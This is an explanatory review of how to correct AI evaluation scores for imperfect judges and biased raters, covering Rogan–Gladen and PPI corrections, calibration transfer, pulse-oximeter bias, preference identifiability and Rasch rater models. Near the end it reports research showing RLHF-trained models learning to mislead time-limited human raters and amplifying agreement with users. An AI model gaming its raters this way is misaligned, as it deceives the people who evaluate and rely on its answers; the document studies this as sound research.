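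Other methods weight judges by reliability. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates each item's hidden quality, how sharply each judge's ratings rise with quality, and how high the quality must be for the judge to give each grade. A judge that rates at random gets almost no weight. The model has far fewer parameters than Dawid and Skene's when ratings have several levels, so it works with a few hundred items. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated better with human ratings than did those of the other methods Ahn tested.

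AGORA also assumes that judges' ratings are independent once an item's quality is fixed. If most of the judges like long answers, its estimate of the hidden quality will partly measure length, and a judge that ignores length will look unreliable. The method also can't remove leniency that all the judges share. It converts the hidden quality back into a score by averaging the judges' expected ratings, so if they all rate one point too high, the final score will be too. Ahn mentions rival methods that model the dependence between judges, but these have to assume what form that dependence takes.

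*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* applies a similar idea to comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers. It extends a standard model in which the chance that one system beats another depends on the difference in their quality, and gives more weight to judges that separate systems more sharply. Its rankings match human preferences better than those from methods that weight judges equally. But the quality scores are relative, like the offsets in triple collocation, so a company can learn which of two systems is better without learning whether either is good.

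### Contradictions that need no labels

An evaluator can use logic to find some shared errors without assuming anything about independence. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72," asking about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must have made the same mistake. The evaluator can count these cases without knowing which claims are true.

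The number of pairs in which both models accept both claims gives a minimum for their shared errors. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim, so the evaluator can be sure of at least 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim, a consistent answer that the evaluator can't distinguish from a correct one without labels.

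After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. The method improves on counting agreements, but it requires claims with a clear opposite, which are easy to write for arithmetic but hard to write for the quality of an essay. It also works worst on the judges an evaluator would most want to use, because a judge that has learned to answer a claim and its opposite consistently rarely contradicts itself, so the method misses almost all of its remaining mistakes.

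## Whether a correction learned on known cases holds for new ones

Contradictions reveal some shared mistakes, but an evaluator who wants the true rate usually has to pay people to label some of the answers. The evaluator can then measure how often the judge errs on the labelled answers and use that to correct its score on unlabelled ones. The corrected score is right only if the judge errs on the unlabelled answers as it did on the labelled ones.

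### Solving for the true rate

The judge in the running example would pass 30% of the answers if they were all wrong and 90% if they were all correct. It passes 66%, which is 60% of the way from 30% to 90%, so 60% of the answers are correct.

The same reasoning works for any judge. Solving the earlier equation, p = Jθ + (1 − q0) with J = q0 + q1 − 1, for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1),

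which here is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In practice the evaluator has only estimates of q0 and q1. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected score that allows for this:

Var ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m₀ + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m₁] / J².

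The first term comes from judging only n answers, and the other two come from estimating specificity from m₀ wrong answers and sensitivity from m₁ correct ones. Suppose people label 200 further answers from the same system and find 120 correct and 80 wrong. The 95% margin of error is then about 10 points either side of 60%. Having the judge grade a million answers instead of 1,000 would reduce it only to about 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

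Intervals can also be wide on real data. When Lee and colleagues estimated how often six chatbots beat their rivals on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, their intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide. The intervals contained the human result at least 95% of the time but were too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of 3 points in p becomes 5 points when J is 0.6, and 30 points when J is 0.1. When J is 0, no correction is possible.

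### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the division. Among the 200 labelled answers, people pass 120 (60%). The judge passes 108 of those and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, which makes 132 (66%). It is therefore too generous by 6 points on average, and the evaluator subtracts that from its score on the other 1,000 answers:

0.66 − (0.66 − 0.60) = 0.60.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the judge:

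estimate = people's pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled ones).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the value that minimizes the variance, which is about 0.53 for the judge in the example. For a much weaker judge that passes 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, that value is about 0.17.

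The table gives the 95% margins for both judges, in percentage points, with 200 labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones. I calculated the figures from the published variance formulas, so they don't depend on a particular dataset.

| Method | Judge with J = 0.6 | Judge with J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People's 200 labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.9 | ±36 |
| PPI | ±6.5 | ±9.1 |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 | ±6.7 |

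In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ matches the most efficient estimator they derived. As the judge gets worse, PPI++ relies more on the human labels, whereas Rogan–Gladen becomes unstable.

In the table, Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels alone. Even the better methods can save only a limited number of labels when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades.

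All these figures depend on the labelled answers being a random sample from the system under test, so a company with ten systems would have to buy ten sets of labels. Rogan–Gladen seems to avoid this expense, because q0 and q1 look like properties of the judge that a company could measure once and use for every system.

### How the worse model can win

Suppose the company measures the judge on model A's answers and also applies the results to model B. B's mistakes are more fluent, so the judge rejects only half of them.

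| | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw rate | Corrected with A's figures | Corrected with its own figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 69% | 65% | 65% |
| Model B | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 74% | 73% | 60% |

B is 5 points worse than A but comes out 8 points better. PPI fails here too, because the judge is 4 points too generous to A, and subtracting the same 4 points from B's 74% leaves 70%, still above A.

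Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived the size of the error in a score corrected with another model's figures:

bias = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J.

Here Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this model, each minus its borrowed value, and J is calculated from the borrowed values. For model B, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.6, or about 13 percentage points.

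The correction could not have fixed the ranking anyway. When two models share the same q0 and q1, the q0 terms cancel, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. The model that led before the correction therefore still leads after it, by a wider margin. Here J is 0.6, so B's raw lead of 5 points became about 8 points (5 / 0.6 = 8.3).

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. In the example, J is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so ΔJ is 0.2. With 50 correct and 50 wrong answers labelled for each model, the margin of error on ΔJ is about 0.22, so the company could easily miss the difference. With 100 of each, the margin is about 0.16, just small enough to detect it. By then the company has labelled 200 of B's answers, which it could have used to correct B directly. Fiedler accepts that this check requires some of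 the labelling that shared calibration was meant to avoid.

A ΔJ of zero doesn't guarantee that the correction holds for B either. If the judge's sensitivity on B were 0.95 and its specificity 0.65, J would be 0.6, the same as for A, yet correcting with A's figures would overstate B's score by 8 points. Comparing each error rate between A and B would reveal the problem.

### Two models on one exam

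Fiedler tested these methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged their reasoning with the final answer letter removed. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. Each figure below is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

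| | Biology, Mistral judging | Biology, Gemma 4 judging | Maths, Mistral judging | Maths, Gemma 4 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's figures for both | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate figures | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

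In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but shared calibration put it 33 or 22 points behind. The 95% intervals lay entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently picked the wrong model. Gemma 3 was already behind on the raw scores, and dividing by Qwen's J (0.38 for Mistral, 0.53 for Gemma 4) widened the gap.

Most of the problem came from sensitivity, the share of correct answers that a judge accepts. Both judges rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but no more than 2.5% of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may not have been mistakes. Fiedler asked the judges whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, while the answer key recorded only whether the final letter was right. A judge could reasonably reject an answer that reached the right letter through poor reasoning.

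Separate calibration removed the false confidence but did not give a useful answer. J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 with Mistral as judge and 0.18 with Gemma 4 as judge, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals ran from about −64 to +53 points and from about −64 to +35 points. PPI++ identified the right winner but estimated its lead at about three times the true size. Doubling the number of labels barely changed the PPI++ estimates, and three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology did not contain the true difference. With judges this weak, PPI++ depends heavily on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma 3 apparently did unusually well.

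The maths results are more worrying in one respect, because the recommended checks did not clearly reveal the problem. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, yet shared calibration estimated that Gemma 3 was 9 or 6 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. With Mistral as the judge, sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. The interval for that difference excluded zero, but an evaluator who looked only at ΔJ would have missed it. PPI++ with separate labels came within about a point of the truth.

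The gap between two models' raw scores can also be right by luck. On the law questions, Mistral overrated both models by nearly the same amount, so the raw gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6. Shared calibration widened the raw gap to 12.6 points.

### Which estimator survives a shift

Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan–Gladen because, they say, only it still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the new one. Suppose the labelled answers come from a system that is right 60% of the time, and the new system is right 90% of the time. If the judge still passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it passes 84% of the new answers. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 90%. PPI subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled answers, 6 points, and gives 78%. This is too low because the average error depends on the share of answers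 that are wrong.

This is correct and consistent with Chen, Lu and colleagues, who compared the methods when the labelled cases are a random sample of the same pool, which rules out any such shift. The disagreement is over whether the true rate can change while the judge's error rates stay the same.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on known and new answers. They justify this by pointing out that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both, but the mistakes the judge has to spot can still differ. Lee and colleagues had in mind a shift in which the true rate changes and the judge's error rates don't. Fiedler's biology case was close to the opposite, with true rates within 5 points of each other while the judges' sensitivity differed by more than 20 points. Lee and colleagues also discuss letting the error rates depend on features such as an answer's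 length, but the evaluator then has to know which features matter and have labels that cover them.

PPI++ cannot avoid the problem by reusing labels. Fiedler proved that if an evaluator calibrates it on one model and tunes λ to give an unbiased estimate for another, λ must equal 1/J, which reduces the method to Rogan–Gladen. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared calibration gave a more biased comparison than the raw scores.

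### Prompts, long tasks and new subjects

A scorer's error rates can also change when only the prompt changes. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, using six kinds of prompt. An automatic scorer recorded whether each response made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, of 0.916 out of 1, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt.

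Those extremes are 1 response in 38 and 7 in 21, and a statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal. The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases comparing a follow-up that expressed certainty with a neutral one. The certain follow-up raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the main rater, a rise that could have been zero.

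Crayton also tried correcting a second comparison with separate Rogan–Gladen figures for each prompt. The correction lowered the scorer's figure from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval, from −14.6 to +19.7, is too wide to use. The main rater's figure was 7.0, while a second rater's was 10.7, close to the uncorrected score. Both raters were language models, so it is unclear which rater's figure the correction should have matched.

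The evaluator's choice of labelled cases also affects the correction. The same scorer's F1 was only 0.669 on a separate sample that Crayton had deliberately filled with difficult responses. Such a sample is good for finding faults, but using its error rates to correct an ordinary batch would overcorrect it.

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and how well a judge grades them may depend heavily on the length of the record. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges grading web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes when the record was short, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps to succeed would look worse than it is, even if the judge never learns which agent it is grading. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so length alone may not be the cause.

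Changing the subject area causes similar problems for judges that give a probability instead of a verdict. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 judges, mostly small open models, estimate how likely answers were to be correct in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summarising. They learned a correction in one area and applied it in another, 1,176 times. These corrections did harm at a rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a simpler correction based on just 16 labels from the new area.

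In these tests, the difference in a system's accuracy between two areas was a poor guide to whether a correction learned in one would work in the other. Afrin and Shihab also proved that no method can guarantee a repair without labels from the new area or some further assumption. For example, a judge might give every answer the same score, even though half the answers are correct in one new area and all of them are correct in another. Without labels, the evaluator cannot tell the two areas apart, so whatever probability the evaluator reports will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

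### Reporting a range where the labels run out

Ameur and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that evaluators give a range instead of a single figure when the labels do not cover all the cases being scored. In their example, 20% of an agent's tasks have no suitable labels. Corrected successes on the other 80% amount to 44.5% of all tasks. The unlabelled tasks could all be failures or all be successes, so the agent's true success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short tasks to the long ones gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

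A range like this may still show which of two agents is better. An agent whose range is 70% to 75% is better than this one, whatever happened on the unlabelled tasks. If another agent's range is 60% to 70%, the evaluator cannot rank it against this one and should say so. The range is valid only if the correction is sound for the other 80% of tasks, and it does not include sampling error, which the evaluator has to add.

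When there is money for human labels, Ameur and colleagues prefer a random audit of the agent's own tasks. The evaluator sets in advance the probability that each task goes to a human, then divides each human correction by that probability. Suppose the judge passes ten failed tasks and each has a 10% chance of an audit. On average one gets audited, and dividing the human's correction of −1 by 0.1 gives −10, which cancels the ten false passes. The method works whatever errors the judge makes, provided that the human labels are right and that chance alone decides which tasks people see.

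In their simulations, auditing 12% of tasks kept the average error at about 2 points. Correcting each type of task separately with 600 labels from elsewhere gave an average error of 19 points, and using 4,800 labels reduced it to 8. In another test with four simulated agents, a single shared correction never recovered the right ranking in 250 attempts. They made the judge's accuracy vary between tasks by design, so the results show how badly a shared correction can fail but not how often it does.

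### Oxygen readings on darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines light through the skin and estimates the oxygen in arterial blood from how much light gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and readings can be too high on darker skin. The reference standard is a laboratory test of arterial blood. If a manufacturer works out the relation between light and oxygen mainly on light-skinned volunteers, that relation may not hold for other patients, just as model A's error rates did not hold for model B.

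*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports how investigators at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, studied what this may do to the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly falters during sleep. They identified breathing events from airflow, which does not depend on skin colour, and checked how many also met an oxygen criterion. Scoring by oxygen picked up roughly 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones. If the oximeter missed a fifth of the events in a patient who had 16 an hour, the count would drop to about 13, below the usual threshold of 15 for moderate apnoea.

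A fixed error would not explain this. An oximeter that always read 3 points too high would still show the right fall in oxygen, because the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. To miss falls, an oximeter has to shrink them, for example by showing a fall from 92% to 88% as a fall from 94% to 92%. A judge with a J below 1 shrinks the differences between systems in the same way. The gap could also be partly real, if oxygen fell less in some participants. Only a reference that does not rely on light through the skin could settle whether it did.

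Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, which summarises a critique by Michael Lipnick and others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about it in 2021, MedTech Dive reports. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes new recommendations for testing and labelling the devices, partly because of concern about skin pigmentation. Under this draft, a device that performs comparably across skin tones should carry a prominent statement saying so, and makers should check the oximeters they already sell. FDA expects some of these to pass without significant changes.

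The draft is not binding, and the FDA had not finalized it as of October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is on the agency's second-tier list for fiscal year 2027, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit.

An AI system trained on oximeter readings would reproduce their error, and an ordinary test would not reveal it. Suppose a hospital trains a program to spot patients with low oxygen and uses oximeter readings as the labels. Among 1,000 patients with lighter skin and 1,000 with darker skin, 100 in each group really have low oxygen. The oximeters detect 95 of them in the first group and 80 in the second, with no false alarms. A program that reproduces these labels will score 100% for both groups on test data from the same oximeters, even though it misses 5 patients with low oxygen in the first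 group and 20 in the second.

If the hospital corrects the second group's count with the sensitivity it measured on the first, it gets 80 / 0.95, or about 84 patients instead of 100. Using the second group's own sensitivity, 0.8, gives the right total. But even with the right total, the hospital would not know which 20 patients the oximeters missed, and it would need to know that to fix the training labels.

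Measuring that sensitivity is also difficult, because doctors tend to order arterial blood tests for patients who already seem ill. Suppose they test all 80 patients in the second group whom the oximeter flagged, but only a quarter of the rest, and find 5 of the 20 it missed. The oximeter then appears to have detected 80 of 85 cases, a sensitivity of 94%, and the corrected count is 85. If the hospital had chosen that quarter at random, it could count each of the 5 patients four times and recover the full 100, but it would have to draw arterial blood from many people who seem well.

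## Whether a rater's bias can be told apart from the rater's standard

A blood test can show that an oximeter reads too high, because the oxygen in a patient's blood does not depend on anyone's opinion. Nobody has such a test for helpfulness. When people compare two chatbot answers and usually pick the longer one, they may be mistaking length for thoroughness, or they may want the extra detail. Correcting for this preference removes an error in the first case, but in the second it removes part of what the evaluator meant to measure.

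### One choice, four explanations

Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain behaviour like this with two hidden parts. A reward function describes how much the person values each outcome. A planner describes how the person gets from those values to a choice, including any biases. Several pairs fit this rater equally well:

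| What the rater values | How the rater chooses | What would suit the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Picks what they value most | Longer answers |
| Accurate answers | Takes length as a sign of accuracy | More accurate answers |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer answer out of habit | Anything |
| Short answers | Picks what they value least | Shorter answers |

Each pair of values and planner predicts every choice the rater makes, so watching more choices would not help tell the pairs apart. More generally, any set of values can be paired with a planner that ignores them and outputs whatever the person actually does. That pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values.

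Even perfect predictions of a rater's judgments would not separate the rater's bias from the rater's standard. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), using a hypothetical table of what a person would do in every situation. A program that followed the table would match the person, including their mistakes. Doing better than the person would require identifying which entries are mistakes, and the table doesn't include that information.

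### Why the simplest explanation does not win

The last row of the table is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can't be ruled out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do with absurd ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour.

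Three degenerate pairs come close to that minimum. The person may value nothing and follow a fixed rule, value doing exactly what they do, or value not doing it and always choose the worst option by their own values. A sensible explanation takes a longer program because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

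Reversing an explanation also adds almost no complexity. If we negate both the values and the way of choosing in the most sensible account of what a person wants, the predictions stay the same. Preferring simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, but their definition of "reasonable" depends on a judgement about how much extra length is acceptable. Second, they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is complex, though they give arguments for it. The point about minus signs does not depend on this conjecture.

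Reasonable people disagree about which of the first two rows of the table describes real raters, though nobody thinks raters choose what they hate. The theorem shows that the rater's choices cannot settle this dispute. Settling it takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to value or about what counts as choosing well.

### Assuming that people choose well

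The most common assumption is that people usually pick what they value more, with some random slips. If v is the value of an answer to the rater, the chance of choosing the long answer L over the short answer S is

P(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(v(S) − v(L))).

AI developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's comparisons into rewards for training. If raters pick the long answer 55% of the time, the model gives it a reward that is higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Raters' random errors cancel out, but the model treats every consistent preference as something they value.

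Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example where this assumption fails because people tend to underestimate how long work will take. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The assumption implies that the student probably wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

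One can add particular biases to the model, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their method infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together, but a few actions were often not enough to identify a single set of preferences. The model also has to include the right biases. If it allows for impatience but not for bad planning, it could infer that the student enjoys writing at night.

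### Learning the bias where the goal is known

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead. They simulated 12 kinds of agent, most of them biased or prone to random choices, looking for rewards on a grid. A program was trained on 7,000 demonstrations with the rewards marked to learn how the agents planned, and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. Plans based on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum reward on average. A program that assumed perfect choices earned 67%, and one that assumed random mistakes earned about 80%.

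Another version had no access to the rewards. It initially assumed that the agents were nearly rational, then adjusted to fit their behaviour, and earned 86.4%. Without that initial assumption it earned only 2.6%, roughly what one would expect from the impossibility result.

Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed. Their programs had to learn to plan with a neural network, which was less accurate than exact planning. With a perfectly rational agent, exact planning earned 98.1% and the network about 87%, a loss large enough to cancel much of the benefit. They also studied no real people and assumed that an agent has the same biases in similar tasks.

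An evaluator of chatbots could try the same approach by finding comparisons where the rater's goal is clear. Suppose a company pads some answers with repetition, and raters pick the padded version 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. On ordinary answers they pick the longer one 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. If the same bias affects both choices, it multiplies the odds by 1.5. Dividing it out leaves odds of 2 to 1, so raters judging content alone would choose the longer answer 67% of the time.

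That figure depends on two assumptions that don't follow from the raters' choices. The first is that nobody values repetition, although a reader new to a subject might. The second is that raters are equally biased towards length whether or not the length carries information.

### Asking people on reflection

It seems easier to ask the rater. An evaluator can show the rater both answers again, point out the padding in the longer one, and see whether the rater still prefers it. If not, the first choice looks like a mistake.

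Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own assessments can separate a rater's bias from the rater's standard, because those assessments also vary. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky asked people which answer to a well-known puzzle about risk was rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values. A response-dependent definition of "helpful" could specify readers who have reflected, but somebody would still have to decide what those readers read before judging and who argues with them.

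This is a good reason not to treat reflection as conclusive, but reflection is still useful. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. If nearly all raters withdraw a choice however the evaluator words the question, few people would insist that the choice showed what the raters really valued. Reflection is least helpful when raters' second thoughts depend on who is asking.

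### Strict graders and weak essays

People who design exams have a version of the same problem. A low mark can mean that the essay was weak or that the examiner was strict. The many-facet Rasch model, which Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* sets out for marks on a scale, separates the two. For a simple pass or fail, it is

ln(chance of a pass / chance of a fail) = ability − difficulty − severity,

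where ability belongs to the person or AI system, difficulty to the task, and severity to the grader. If several graders mark the same work, the model can show which are stricter.

It cannot show which are right. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0, one grader passes 73% of a system's answers and a second passes 50%. Two accounts fit exactly:

| | System's ability | First grader's severity | Second grader's severity |
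|---|---|---|---|
| First grader fair, second harsh | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First grader lenient, second fair | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Adding 1 to the ability and both severities turns the second row into the first without changing any prediction. The data show that the second grader is stricter than the first by 1, but not where fair grading lies. Panels of judges that share a bias have a similar problem, but here even unlimited data from graders who err independently would not help.

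Software for these models therefore needs an extra constraint. Linacre, in *Center facet =*, a manual page for the program Facets, warns that without enough constraints the estimates are "ambiguous (non-identified)". The usual constraint sets the average severity to zero. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, instead sets one grader's severity to zero. Both are legitimate ways to fix a scale, but a reader can easily mistake zero for "fair".

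Under the averaging rule, the two graders have severities of −0.5 and 0.5, and the system's estimated ability is 0.5. If the company replaces the second grader with one exactly like the first, both severities become 0 and the system's estimated ability rises to 1, even though the system has not improved.

### What anchors assume

To compare two tests with different graders, examiners can include some of the same graders and tasks in both. Uto describes keeping the values estimated for these shared graders and tasks in the first test fixed while estimating the remaining values in the second. Linacre has suggested sharing at least five of each, though Uto says Linacre gave no justification. The method assumes that the shared graders have not changed between tests. If they have all become stricter, the lower marks will make the second test's candidates seem weaker than they are.

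Linking the two tests through graders who marked both carries the first test's zero point over to the second, so it cannot show whether that zero was fair. To check the zero, an evaluator needs anchors of known quality, such as essays that experts have placed on the scale. If the experts give an essay a 0 and the first grader passes essays of that quality 73% of the time, the grader's severity is −1, which is lenient. But if the experts were too harsh and the essay deserves a 1, the grader's severity is 0. The evaluator can use the anchors to decide whether the grader is lenient only by trusting the experts.

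Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. The models' correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who looked only at correlation would have thought them much alike. When Sunkavalli measured severity from the models' own average instead of the human marks, the ranking and the 219-point spread stayed the same. The human marks determined only where zero severity lay, and the essay collection doesn't record who gave them.

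Anchoring can still help a lot. Measured against human marks, 30 to 100 anchor essays removed most of the error that recalibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of wrongful fails at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. Upgrading a model also shifted its marks by up to 133 points. A school might mistake that shift for a change in its students unless it kept re-marking the same anchors.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the same models to human ratings of AI output. The correction keeps a system from scoring lower because it happened to get strict raters, but if all the raters are too generous, the corrected ratings will be too.

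### Whose threshold for hate speech

A rater's severity is harder to interpret when the label depends on observers. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used social media comments that more than 11,000 people had rated by answering ten questions, which ranged from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from people, then placed nine language models on that scale. All nine found signs of hatefulness more readily than the median person.

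Whether this makes the models biased depends on whether the median person has the right threshold. Sachdeva and Boudol ask who should set the scale, and let the models set their own for comparison. The two scales ranked the comments similarly (a rank correlation of 0.92) but spaced the questions differently. The models needed much stronger evidence before saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. They seemed to read these questions more literally than people did, which is a mistake only if the designers meant something looser. They also seemed to use the general label "hate speech" more broadly than people did.

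The effect of question order is easier to classify. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models gave significantly less hateful ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings fell by nearly half. Question order has nothing to do with the comment, so this is a bias whichever threshold is right. An evaluator can find such biases without settling the standard, as long as everyone agrees that some feature should make no difference.

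### What human graders of AI prefer

By 2024, researchers had found several consistent tendencies in how people rate AI answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people tended to choose longer answers in several collections of comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported that an assertive tone made raters less likely to notice factual errors. The preferences for length and agreement could be matters of taste, but overlooking a factual error is a mistake by the rater's own standard.

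In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on human approval. People with limited time judged whether the model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Training made the model more persuasive but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Because these tasks had known answers, the researchers could tell that the raters were making more mistakes rather than applying a different standard.

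Even a slight preference can matter. In the comparisons examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the preferred answer was only about three words longer on average, but *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that training greatly amplifies a small preference for length. This can happen because a standard form of this training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(r/b), where r is the answer's reward and b is a setting that limits how far the model can move. For example, if raters favour agreeing answers 55% to 45%, the reward gap is 0.2. With b at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time would agree 88% of the time.

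More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is less uniform than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons, using a language model to score how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and to judge whether the claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

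| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where the user was right. The third row is more troubling, and its results differ across the three datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who judge answers on an open site. HH-RLHF's raters were paid workers who imagined that they had written the request, and Community Alignment's raters came from five countries, for a project on differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends partly on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

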